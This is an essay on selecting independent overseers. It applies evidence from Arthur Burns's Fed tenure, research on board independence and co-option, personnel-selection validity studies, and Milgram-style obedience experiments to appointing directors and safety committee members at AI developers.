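President Nixon nominated Arthur Burns to chair the Federal Reserve in 1969. Prices rose by 6.5% a year during his eight years in the job, although he had outstanding credentials and seemed to be the sort of strict central banker that Rogoff would later recommend. He had been an economics professor at Columbia, had run the National Bureau of Economic Research for ten years and had been President Eisenhower's chief economic adviser. In a 1957 book, *Prosperity without Inflation*, he had warned that even gradual inflation could accelerate and end in depression. *Arthur Burns and Inflation* (1998), by the Fed economist Robert Hetzel, describes him as "fiercely opposed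 to inflation".

Nixon had reason to care about interest rates. He partly blamed rising unemployment for his defeat in the 1960 election, and in 1971 unemployment was about 6% with another election a year away. He also recorded his conversations, and Abrams (2006) transcribed the relevant tapes in *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns*, so readers can follow the pressure on Burns almost week by week.

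On 10 October 1971, Nixon told Burns he was worried about losing office and dismissed the idea that banks had too much money to lend. Burns replied that banks already had plenty, said he was worried about interest rates "exploding", and predicted that the economy would recover. A month later, Burns called Nixon to say the Fed was cutting the rate at which it lends to banks.

Burns sounded different by 10 December, when he told Nixon he had cut the rate again, to 4.5%, partly to put the committee on notice that he wanted "more aggressive steps" at its meeting four days later. "Time is getting short," he said. Nixon advised him to kick the committee "in the rump a little". The committee voted unanimously for easier money, but one member recorded "serious doubts" and another voted reluctantly. Its vice chairman, Alfred Hayes, urged great caution. By then, only four of the twelve regional Reserve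 Banks had adopted Burns's lower rate.

The White House wasn't satisfied. On Christmas Eve, Nixon and his budget director, George Shultz, discussed how they had reminded Burns that the president chooses the Fed's other governors, to show him he didn't have "complete control". In February, Nixon told aides that "war is going to be declared" if Burns didn't come around. Minutes later Nixon met Burns and said he didn't care what the Fed did in April. Monetary policy takes months to affect the economy, so anything done after April would come too late to matter in the November election. By the time they met, the interest rate that banks charge each other overnight had fallen to 3.43%, from 5.32% in October.

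The law protected Burns from removal over a disagreement about interest rates, so Nixon threatened his influence and reputation instead. According to Nixon's speechwriter William Safire, the White House leaked a plan to enlarge the Fed's board, which would have let Nixon appoint a majority of the new members. It also planted a false story that Burns had asked for a large pay rise, when he had suggested a pay cut.

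Nixon won in a landslide. Inflation was 3.6% in 1972, under wage and price controls, and rose to 9.6% in 1973 and 11.8% in 1974. Abrams and Butkiewicz (2012), in *The Political Business Cycle*, conclude from further tapes that Nixon understood the risks and accepted them in order to win.

### Whether the pressure changed his decisions

The main evidence that Burns gave way is the timing. Unemployment rose only from 5.8% to 6.0% before the December call, which seems too little to explain why he went from recently worrying about excess lending to pushing a reluctant committee to do more. Hayes, who was not a friend of the president, had the same statistics and wanted caution.

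Economists who blame mistaken ideas have good evidence too. Burns believed that inflation came from special causes, such as wage demands, which the Fed could do little about. He had been calling for wage and price controls since May 1970, when Nixon still opposed them, which is hard to explain if he only wanted to please the president. Once the controls began in August 1971, he could reasonably expect them to hold prices down while lower interest rates reduced unemployment. Romer and Romer (2013) argue in *The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History* that the Fed failed to act in both the 1930s and the 1970s because its leaders believed monetary policy had little effect.

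Mistaken ideas explain the decade as a whole better than pressure does, since inflation remained a problem long after Nixon had won his election. Lubik, Matthes and Sablik (2016), in *The Burns Disinflation of 1974*, even trace the Fed's eventual success against inflation to a gradual change of policy that began under Burns. Pressure better explains the winter of 1971. Abrams thinks nobody may ever settle the question, and both explanations could be true. If Burns thought low interest rates would do little harm, he could have given Nixon what he wanted with very little loss of self-respect.

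Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, tried to measure how such pressure affects prices. He searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 of them, including 34 with Burns in the second half of 1971, while Bill Clinton had six in eight years.

Presidents also talk to the Fed for innocent reasons, such as asking for advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore used a statistical model of the economy to look for periods in which contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices went up, beyond what earlier economic conditions would predict. He set the model to treat late 1971 as a case of political pressure. He estimates that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's raises prices by about 7% over the following decade, or roughly 0.7% a year. He found little sign that it raises output or employment.

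Drechsel's estimate can't be used to test whether Burns gave in, because the model assumes that Burns did. The model also assumes that pressure raises prices at first, so Drechsel used the data to estimate how large the rise is and how long it lasts. He checked the result by adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s and found similar effects.

Anyone vetting Burns carefully could have found a warning in Nixon's book *Six Crises* (1962). Nixon describes approvingly how Burns visited him in March 1960, when Nixon was vice president, to tell him that the economy was likely to dip before the election and to urge looser credit and more military spending to prevent it. Burns's published opinions suggested he was a hawk, but this visit was the one relevant thing he was known to have done. It suggested that he would loosen credit to help Nixon win, which Nixon probably saw as a qualification.

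### Overseers who used to work for AI developers

Nobody has yet gathered data on enough AI overseers' careers to repeat these studies on them. As far as the evidence from other fields applies, a past job at an AI developer is a poor reason to reject a candidate. An appointer can infer from it that she probably understands the technology, but much less about whether she will be lenient. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, and his years there are a weaker guide to how he will vote on OpenAI's safety committee than what he still stands to gain or lose from the company. An appointer should ask any former employee whether she still owns shares and would like to go back.

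An overseer's next job is a bigger worry in AI than it was in the patent office. Patent examiners could choose from many law firms, but only a few companies build frontier models, so someone who tests those models for the government may be testing nearly all her likely future employers. If the patent results apply to AI, she will be most tempted to be lenient while those companies are hiring heavily. She might also be too harsh on one developer to please its rival, a risk that an appointer worried only about leniency would miss. Limits on later employment can reduce these temptations, though Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that such limits may also deter talented people.

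A government tester's incentives also depend on whether people outside the company can see her work. If she publishes a serious flaw in a model, she gains a reputation that other employers may value, as the SEC's lawyers did. If her reports stay confidential, the developer may be the only potential employer that knows how good or how difficult she was. CAISI's decision to stop publishing its research could therefore make its staff more lenient, even if the White House never asks them to change a report.

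Burns's career suggests also asking a candidate whether she thinks saying no would achieve anything. He sincerely hated inflation but doubted that the Fed could do much about it. Similarly, a member of an AI safety committee may be sincerely afraid of a dangerous model and still vote to release it because she believes a competitor will release something similar within weeks.

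## Company directors: independence, personal ties and values

Directors supervise executives from inside the company, whereas regulators and central bankers work outside the companies their decisions affect. The executives have often helped choose the directors, and they provide most of what the directors know about the company. Stock exchanges try to address this by requiring independent directors.

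### What independence requires

The New York Stock Exchange requires most of its listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Only independent directors may sit on the committees that oversee the accounts, set executives' pay and nominate new directors. A board can call a director independent only if it finds that she has no material relationship with the company. Some ties disqualify her automatically, such as having worked for the company in the past three years or having received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, excluding director's fees. Certain business dealings and close relatives' jobs can also disqualify her. Friendship with the chief executive doesn't automatically disqualify her, and she may own a lot of the company's shares.

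Bhagat and Black (1998) found no evidence that American companies with more independent boards do better in the long run. Their paper, *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, was the first large statistical study of the question. The relation turned positive in American data for 2003 to 2007, after the stock exchanges had tightened their rules, so their finding may not hold for every period.

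Either result is hard to interpret, since successful chief executives can bargain for weaker boards. In *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) therefore suggest reading many of these studies as evidence about both how companies select directors and what difference the directors make.

A board can also become more independent on paper without changing its members. When stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors, some companies had to replace directors. Others complied by reclassifying existing directors under the new definition, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017).

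Company performance is a poor measure of the people who oversee an AI developer, because a director who stops a dangerous release may cost shareholders money. A more useful measure is whether directors will dismiss a failing chief executive, limit his pay or vote against him.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) tested whether directors are softer on a chief executive who was already in charge when they joined. The researchers call such directors co-opted because they assume that he had a say in choosing them and that they feel some allegiance to him. The data cover the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010. On the average board, 69% of directors were formally independent, but about half of these had joined under the chief executive they were supposed to supervise.

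Boards are normally more likely to remove a chief executive when the company's shares do badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link was about two thirds weaker on boards where the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive was 32 percentage points, or one standard deviation, above average. Chief executives with more such directors also earned more, though their pay did not depend any more on results. The estimate implies that a chief executive whose directors had all joined after him would earn about 25% more than one whose directors had all been there before him. The share of formally independent directors explained little about dismissals or pay.

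Co-opted directors, meaning those who joined the board after the chief executive took office, were no tougher on him if they were formally independent. Independent directors who had joined before him seemed to restrain him. Companies with more of them paid him less and were more likely to dismiss him after poor returns, even though these directors had usually hired him.

Another possible explanation is that chief executives who last long enough to see most of the board replaced are simply good at the job, so Coles and colleagues adjusted for how long each had served. They also used the exchanges' 2002 rule change as a natural experiment. The rule was meant to make boards more independent, but it increased co-option because companies without an independent majority had to recruit new directors, all of whom joined under the sitting chief executive and so counted as co-opted. At these companies,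 co-option was again linked to higher pay and weaker discipline, although the result for discipline was only borderline significant. The study's measure of dismissal is also crude, since it counts every chief executive who left before turning 60 as forced out.

More recent work has found both harm and benefit. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, linked co-opted boards to takeover defences, higher executive pay and poor financial results. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links co-opted independent directors to more innovation, apparently because executives try riskier projects when they don't expect to lose their jobs over a failure. Tolerance of risky projects may help a company produce patents, but it is not what the public needs from someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

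Researchers use the date of appointment because they usually can't find out who chose a director. Since 2003 American companies have had to disclose who recommended each new independent director. *Searching For Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2023) found this information missing for 74% of new independent directors. Where companies did disclose it, search firms had recommended 44% of the directors, sitting independent directors 30%, and chief executives or other executives 20%.

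Appointment dates would be a misleading measure of directors' independence at Anthropic. Dario Amodei has led the company from the start, so every outside director joined under him, including those the trustees chose. Anyone appointing directors there would need to know how much influence he had over each choice.

She should also ask who assigns directors to committees. Kim (2009), in *Three Essays on Corporate Boards*, studied the hundred largest American companies from 1996 to 2006. Directors who worked for the company or had financial or family ties to it made up 21% of the audit committee where the chief executive took a direct part in assigning committee seats, compared with 8% elsewhere. After new rules excluded chief executives from these decisions, such directors lost seats even on committees where the rules still allowed them, such as finance. Companies would have had little reason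 to move these directors if they had put them there for their expertise. An AI developer's safety committee could likewise be weak if the chief executive helps choose its members, even if the board as a whole is strong.

### Ties that the rules ignore

A director who joined before the chief executive may still be a friend. *It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) looked for likely friendships at the hundred largest American companies. It counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if they shared at least two of five things: university, military service, home region, academic field and industry. One was enough if both also had a tie to the same third person. Formally, 87% of the boards had an independent majority, but only 62% did once Hwang and Kim stopped counting socially tied directors as independent.

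The version of the study in Kim's dissertation describes the board of Cardinal Health in 2000. Ten of its thirteen directors were formally independent, but only five of those ten also had no social ties to the chief executive. One of the ten had the same home town as the chief executive, had gone to the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

Formally independent boards paid their chief executives about as much as other boards did. Boards where most directors were both formally and socially independent paid about $3.3 million a year less; the average package was $12.8 million. They also cut pay more when the share price fell and were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results.

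The extra pay that went with social ties tended to precede worse operating results. Complicated companies may need both highly paid chief executives and friendly advisers, but that wouldn't explain the worse results. A more serious problem is that Hwang and Kim measured similarity rather than friendship. Two people who studied economics at the same university twenty years apart may never have met, and friends may have none of the five things in common.

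When regulators ban one kind of tie, companies may appoint directors with another kind. Kim's dissertation also reports that, after the rules tightened in 2002, some companies replaced departing audit committee members who had financial or family ties with people who had social ties to the chief executive. These companies then manipulated their reported earnings more than companies that didn't make such replacements.

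Company donations can also compromise a director. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* reports more excess pay for chief executives whose companies gave to charities connected with members of the pay committee. Many overseers of AI developers work for universities or nonprofits, so an appointer should ask whether the developer funds a candidate's employer, even if none of the money reaches the candidate. A board seat can itself create a sense of obligation. *Courtesy calls for reciprocity* reports that Chinese directors who especially valued their appointment acted less independently in return. If the chief executive picks the candidate, a modest career could therefore be a disadvantage, because the candidate may be more grateful for the seat.

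### Praise as a qualification

Sometimes candidates have already published their opinion of the company. In *Hiring Cheerleaders* (2012), Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy studied stock analysts who later became independent directors of companies they had covered. Of their recommendations as analysts, 82% were to buy, compared with 57% for other analysts. They had also performed worse than average, so the companies don't seem to have chosen them for their judgement. Companies with executives on the committee that nominates directors were more likely to appoint such analysts.

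The study shows more about how companies choose directors than about how the directors later behaved. It is still useful to people who appoint directors, because the analysts had relevant track records and would have passed an ordinary independence check. Before appointing someone to an AI developer's board, they could read what the candidate has said about that developer's earlier releases and check whether any praise was deserved. An analyst who recommended the shares and was right would be less worrying than one who recommended them whatever happened.

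### How often directors refuse

Board meetings are normally private, but *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes span a year at each company and cover 402 board and committee meetings in total.

The boards rejected the chief executive's proposals, wholly or partly, in about 2.5% of their decisions, and in 1% of those on business matters. Management presented them with a single option 99% of the time. Sometimes the boards didn't get to decide. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new partner himself and then informed the board, which only had to approve the legal papers two meetings later. The chief executive of an AI developer could likewise decide on a release and then inform the board, unless the company's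 rules require a vote.

In 63% of meetings, the directors did more than agree, for example by asking for information or changing part of a proposal. They also argued before voting, and those in the minority often went on to vote with everyone else. Some of the proposals they approved may already have taken account of their objections, so how often they refused proposals understates their influence.

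At two of the companies, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget needed large cuts. One board insisted on a new budget. The other approved the original proposal after the chief executive said he regarded the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence. Both boards had seen the problem, but the directors' résumés would probably not have shown which board would be firm enough to act on it.

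These directors may differ from directors elsewhere because government ministers appoint them and they earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expected boards with stronger financial incentives to be more active. But at an AI developer such incentives could also make directors more eager to release a profitable model.

Even directors who are willing to object need time to find out what they should object to. ECGI (2026), a network of corporate governance researchers, reported from a roundtable in Singapore that boards are limited more by their capacity than by the quality of their directors. Regulators keep adding to boards' duties, while the time for discussion stays the same. A candidate who sits on four other boards may not have time to read an evaluation that should worry her.

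### Who dissents, and what happens next

Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to disclose how independent directors vote. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected 859 proposals on which at least one independent director dissented between 2004 and 2012. According to a survey they cite, the average board considered about 27 proposals a year, and China had well over a thousand listed companies, so independent directors dissented on far fewer than 1% of proposals.

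Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal, at the same company and under the same chief executive. Younger directors dissented more often than older ones, and so did directors with better reputations, as measured by press coverage and the number of boards they sat on. Directors in their second term also dissented more than those in their first. Chinese rules allow only two terms, so second-term directors don't need the support of management or the large shareholders to stay on, as first-term directors do.

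The result for age goes against the earlier suggestion that people late in their careers make safer overseers. But the votes in China were public, so young directors could build a reputation for standing up to management, as the SEC's lawyers could in open court. Boards normally vote in private, where ambition may instead discourage young directors from opposing management.

Dissenting seems to have helped the Chinese directors who did it. They later gained more seats on other boards than colleagues who had gone along with the same proposals, and regulators were less likely to punish them when a company broke the rules. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* reports a different long-run result. Investors valued vigilant directors, but the market for board seats didn't reward them, possibly because the controlling shareholders who fill many of those seats prefer lax ones.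 Both findings could be right if some companies want a strict director to reassure investors and others want a quiet one.

Directors rarely blocked a proposal by dissenting, but they alerted other people to it. Companies' share prices fell by an average of 2.6% around the time of a dissent, and press coverage rose to more than four times its normal level. Banks lent less to these companies, and regulators took more enforcement actions against them. A lone director on an AI developer's board could have a similar effect only if someone outside the company learned of her vote.

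Loyalty to a particular person also affected when Chinese directors spoke up. Ma and Khanna, in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that independent directors were more likely to dissent after the board chair who had appointed them left, or in the 60 days before. Their values and expertise are unlikely to have changed at just that moment, so they probably had doubts earlier but kept quiet while they still owed the chair something or hoped for something in return. A director's silence under the chair who appointed her may therefore be weak evidence of how she would act under someone else.

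### Directors' values

Some directors may favour shareholders because they think it is right, rather than out of loyalty or fear. Renée Adams, Amir Licht and Lilach Sagiv (2011) investigated this in *Shareholders and Stakeholders*, a survey of directors and chief executives of listed companies in Sweden. They measured respondents' personal values with a standard psychological questionnaire. They also asked what respondents would decide in short business dilemmas, drawn from real court cases, in which shareholders' interests conflicted with those of others, such as employees or the local community.

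Directors who cared more about achievement, power and independence of thought tended to side with shareholders, while those who cared more about universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature) tended to side with the other parties. Values explained only part of the variation in the answers, so many directors would not fit the pattern. But the results suggest that directors bring fairly general attitudes to these conflicts and don't simply work out what the law requires. This matters for a public benefit corporation, whose directors may lawfully put other people's interests ahead of profit but don't have to.

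A director who answers such a questionnaire isn't under pressure. Nobody will dismiss her for her answer, her colleagues aren't waiting for her to agree, and her shares won't lose value. The scenario also states plainly whose interests conflict, whereas an executive who wants to release a model will probably present the release as good for everybody. The survey therefore shows only which side directors tend to favor, and only when the conflict is already obvious.

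Even the direction in which a director's values would push her vote on AI is hard to predict. A director with strongly universalist values might delay a model because it could help someone make a weapon, or release it quickly because it could help researchers cure diseases. An appointer would learn more by giving candidates realistic test results and asking what else they would want to know before deciding. A candidate who wants the job could still tailor her answers, which Swedish directors had little reason to do.

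### Two candidates for one seat

AI developers have too few directors for statistics like these, and most public benefit corporations are private companies that publish little about their boards, so whoever appoints their directors has to rely on evidence from ordinary companies. Suppose an AI developer has a vacancy on its seven-member board and is considering two candidates.

Nora runs a software company that has never done business with the developer, so she is formally independent. The chief executive suggested her. They studied computer science at the same university, and she has praised his products in interviews for years. Tomas worked for the developer as an engineer until two years ago, so stock exchange rules wouldn't count him as independent for another year. He has sold his shares. An outside body found him without asking the chief executive and will decide whether he gets a second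 term.

| Evidence | Nora | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Formal independence (Bhagat and Black) | Passes, but this is little reason to expect better company results | Fails, but this is little reason to expect worse ones |
| Who was in charge at the time of appointment (Coles and colleagues) | Softer on the chief executive | Also softer by date, though the reason for expecting it is missing |
| Social ties (Hwang and Kim) | Softer, because they share a university and a field | Not independent by their measure either, because of his old job |
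| Earlier praise (Cohen and colleagues) | A warning sign, unless the products deserved it | No warning sign |
| Votes in China (Jiang and colleagues) | Less likely to dissent while she needs the chief executive's support for a second term | Freer to oppose the chief executive, less free to oppose the outside body |
| Values (Adams, Licht and Sagiv) | Unknown until someone asks | Unknown until someone asks |

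The evidence favours Tomas, mainly because of who chose him. If we count Nora as co-opted and Tomas as not, choosing her would raise the co-opted share of the board by one seventh, or about 14 percentage points. If we scale down the estimates from Coles and colleagues in proportion, the link between poor returns and the chief executive's dismissal would be nearly 30% weaker on an otherwise average board, and their pay would be about 3% higher. These figures are averages across many companies, and nobody has shown that directors who are strict about pay are also strict about dangerous products.

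Tomas's old job could still be a problem. He may have close friends among the engineers whose work he would have to delay, and none of the measures in the table would detect those friendships. The appointer should ask him about them, and whether he hopes to work for his old employer again.

She should also consider what the outside body wants. If its members came to favour a risky release, perhaps because they had grown close to the company, Tomas might find opposing them as hard as Nora would find opposing the chief executive.

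## Background checks, interviews and tests of integrity

An appointer choosing between Nora and Tomas would probably interview them both and ask other people about them. She could also give them a written test and check whether they have ever been in trouble. Employers use the same methods to hire staff, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how well those methods work.

### Interviews and tests

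Most of this research measures how well people do ordinary jobs, usually from their supervisors' ratings. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares its estimates with the influential ones that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. In about one workplace in ten, the correlation would be lower than the figure in the table's last column.

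| Tool | 1998 estimate (r) | Revised estimate (r) | Lower in a tenth of workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | -0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | -0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions about the job, and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview is more like a conversation. About 64% of candidates who score above the median in a structured interview will also perform above the median on the job, compared with 56% for an unstructured interview. Years of experience predict almost nothing about job performance, although announcements of new overseers tend to emphasize them.

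The old estimates were too high because researchers had overcorrected for the people missing from their data. If a company hires only the top half of applicants on a test, the scores of those it hires vary about 60% as much as all the applicants' scores. Researchers therefore raise the correlation by about two thirds to estimate what it would have been among all applicants. But in about 80% of studies, the people tested were existing employees whom the company had chosen in some other way. Their scores vary nearly as much as applicants' would, so the right correction is usually less than 10%. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that researchers had routinely applied the large correction to both kinds of study. Critics object that most of the new estimates have no such correction, so the true figures may be somewhat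 higher.

The best tools on the list resemble the job. An interviewer who asks "tell me about a time when..." collects a sample of the candidate's past behaviour, while a personality test measures a general trait that may not matter at work. Employers can also combine tools. Sackett and colleagues tried every combination of up to five common ones, and the average correlation was 0.47.

These figures are respectable, but a supervisor's rating is a strange way to judge an overseer. A safety committee member who delays a profitable model may be doing her job very well, but the chief executive would probably rate her badly for it. Interviews may even favour the wrong person if the interviewers like candidates who seem easy to work with.

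### Integrity tests

Integrity tests are questionnaires about people's attitudes to dishonesty, past behaviour or related personality traits. Employers use them to avoid hiring people who will steal, skip work or break rules. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 correlations and estimated that the tests correlate at 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance.

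Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, were more selective about which studies they included, partly because so much of the evidence was unpublished data from companies that sell the tests. They found that the correlation between test scores and misconduct at work depended heavily on the source of the misconduct data. It was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.11 when other people reported it and 0.15 when the data came from the employer's records.

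The higher figure may partly measure candour, because someone who admits to theft on the test will probably also admit it to a researcher later, and someone who lies on the test can lie again. But employers' records leave out undiscovered thefts, so 0.15 could be too low.

The companies that sell the tests said the results confirmed that the tests predict misconduct, and blamed the study's cautious conclusions on its limited scope (Harris, Jones and colleagues, *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, 2012). *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 2012) complained that the new analysis used only part of the available data. Van Iddekinge and colleagues answered in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the studies they could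 get from the 1993 analysis met their criteria.

Even if publishers' claims about their integrity tests are right, someone using the tests to choose an overseer for an AI developer would learn mainly whether a candidate is likely to steal or skip work, and an overseer who does neither can still give in to a chief executive.

### People who have broken the rules before

American financial advisers have public disciplinary records, so researchers can test whether people who have broken the rules tend to do it again. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied all US advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of these were repeat offenders. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

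A record of misconduct is therefore a useful warning. But if 7% of advisers offend at five times the average rate, they commit about 35% of new misconduct. Advisers with clean records commit the rest, so a firm that hired only them would still face nearly two thirds of the misconduct.

Many firms hired financial advisers with a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those found another job in the industry. Their new employers could have looked up their records, and many presumably did. Including the half who kept their jobs, roughly 72% stayed in the industry.

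Some of the repeat offending may be due more to the firms than to the advisers. At some of the largest firms, more than 15% of advisers had records of misconduct, while other firms had clean records. An adviser who misled customers at a firm that rewarded it might behave better elsewhere, and one with a clean record might start misleading customers after joining such a firm.

A check for past misconduct would be even less complete for an overseer of an AI developer. A financial adviser's customers notice when they lose money and can complain. A committee member who votes to release a model she thinks is dangerous may have broken no rule, and nobody will complain if nothing goes wrong.

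### An experiment on refusing

Few hiring studies test what people do when somebody in charge asks them to do something wrong. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) put 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam in that situation.

A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student for the names of a few fellow students. He then described an experiment in Rome in which he and a colleague had kept six people from seeing or hearing anything. All six had panicked, and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on because stopping would have spoiled the data. Now he wanted to repeat it on students, whose brains might be more sensitive.

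He asked the student to write a message persuading the people they had named to take part. The message had to sound enthusiastic, use at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and not mention the harm. He left the student alone for three minutes to think, then led them to a computer in another room and left them alone there for seven minutes. That room had a mailbox and forms for reporting the research anonymously to an ethics committee. The sensory deprivation study didn't exist, and the researchers only wanted to see what the student would do.

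They also described the situation to 138 other students, and asked what they would do and what the average student would do.

| | Obeyed | Refused | Reported the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| What others said they would do | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| What others expected of the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |

Nine of the 14 students who reported the research had also written the message, so about 83% of all the students wrote it. Those who wrote it could have left at any time without penalty, and they were putting their friends and fellow students at risk.

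The predictions are a reason to doubt the value of asking candidates in interviews what they would do under pressure. Nearly all the students said they would refuse or report, so an interviewer could hardly have used their answers to identify those who actually would. The students were somewhat more realistic about other people than about themselves, which is a reason to ask a candidate's colleagues what the candidate would do, though the colleagues would probably be too optimistic as well.

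Bocchiaro and colleagues then looked for differences between the students who obeyed, refused and reported. They measured six broad personality traits, including honesty and humility, and whether a student tended to care about other people's gains as well as their own. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures, or in gender or religious affiliation. There was weak evidence that students who reported the research had stronger faith.

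Only 21 students refused and 14 reported, so the study could easily have missed real differences. The researchers said they would have needed more than 250 participants to look for them properly. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer, 2024) calculated correlations from the same data. Reporting correlated at 0.23 with openness to new experience and at -0.25 with emotionality, which includes fearfulness. Those are about as large as most effects of personality. But the correlation with honesty and humility, which an appointer would probably care about most, was 0.02.

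People who score higher on honesty are, however, less likely to cheat when they have the chance, according to *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018), a reanalysis of 16 studies. In Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr's (2016) laboratory game about fraud, the same trait correlated at 0.30 with reporting the fraud, according to Fischer and colleagues. So honest people may be more willing to report wrongdoing in some situations than in others. An overseer also has to stop someone else from doing wrong, which is harder than not cheating.

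Outside the laboratory, people who see wrongdoing seem to report it more often. Fischer and colleagues cite surveys in which 26% of witnesses at a military base and 39% in the Australian public sector said they had reported it. Those employees had more than ten minutes to decide. Overseers also have more time than the students did, and refusing is part of their job, but they may have more to lose than the students, who had almost nothing at stake.

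### Milgram's experiments

The Amsterdam study was a milder successor to the experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter instructed them to give another person an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The other person was acting and received no shocks. In the best-known version, 62.5% of volunteers continued to 450 volts, about 500 times the share psychiatrists had predicted from a description of the experiment.

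Milgram also ran many less famous versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum overall. The share varied enormously:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The volunteer reads out the words while somebody else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| The volunteer gives the shocks and hears cries from the next room | 25 of 40 |
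| The experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 4 of 20 |
| Two fellow volunteers, who are really actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Different people took part in each version, but it's very unlikely that Milgram happened to recruit 37 cruel people for one and only one for another. An appointer who knew which version a volunteer would face could often have predicted his behavior without knowing anything about his character.

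For a safety committee, the most encouraging result is the one in which Milgram's two actors stopped taking part. A member who might give in alone could hold firm if two colleagues refuse first, so an appointer should consider who will sit together as well as each candidate. Protesting without refusing to take part may not be enough. In a French version staged as a television game show, a production assistant rushed on stage and asked the host to stop because the game was immoral. The host dismissed the objection, and 74% of contestants still obeyed, compared with 81% when nobody protested.

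Psychologists still disagree about why the volunteers obeyed. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, describe several explanations, including that people dread confronting somebody face to face. In versions of the experiment where volunteers could stop without a direct clash, an average of about 11% went to the end, compared with about 55% in the others. If this explanation is right, submitting written votes before meeting the executives might make it easier for committee members to refuse.

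Another explanation is that the volunteers believed in the research and wanted to help the scientist. Grzyb and Dolinski doubt this, and prefer Milgram's view that people stop feeling responsible when they carry out someone else's orders. They tested whether volunteers would feel more responsible, and obey less, if they had taught the other person the material. In a shortened version of the experiment, 77.5% of these volunteers pressed every switch, compared with 90% of those who had only tested the other person. With 40 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

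Character still made some difference. For *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (2015), Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues telephoned 66 of the French game show's contestants eight months later and gave them a personality questionnaire, presented as part of an opinion poll. Contestants who scored higher on conscientiousness (self-discipline and a sense of duty) and agreeableness tended to have gone to higher voltages, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.26. Both traits usually make people better colleagues, and the revised hiring estimates give conscientiousness a correlation of 0.21 with job performance. An appointer who picks the most dutiful and pleasant candidate may therefore get someone who finds it hard to refuse an order.

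The researchers also asked contestants whether they had ever signed petitions, joined unofficial strikes or occupied buildings, or might do so. This was the study's closest equivalent to a track record of defiance. Contestants who were more willing to do these things tended to stop earlier, but the link was weak and statistically significant only among women.

### Character and situation

The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that traits measured by questionnaire rarely correlate with behaviour at more than 0.20 to 0.30. Researchers later found roughly the same correlation between attitudes and behaviour. Some philosophers concluded that people are mistaken about character. John Doris argues in *Character and Consistency* that we often can't explain or predict people's behaviour by calling them brave or honest, because people are so sensitive to their situation.

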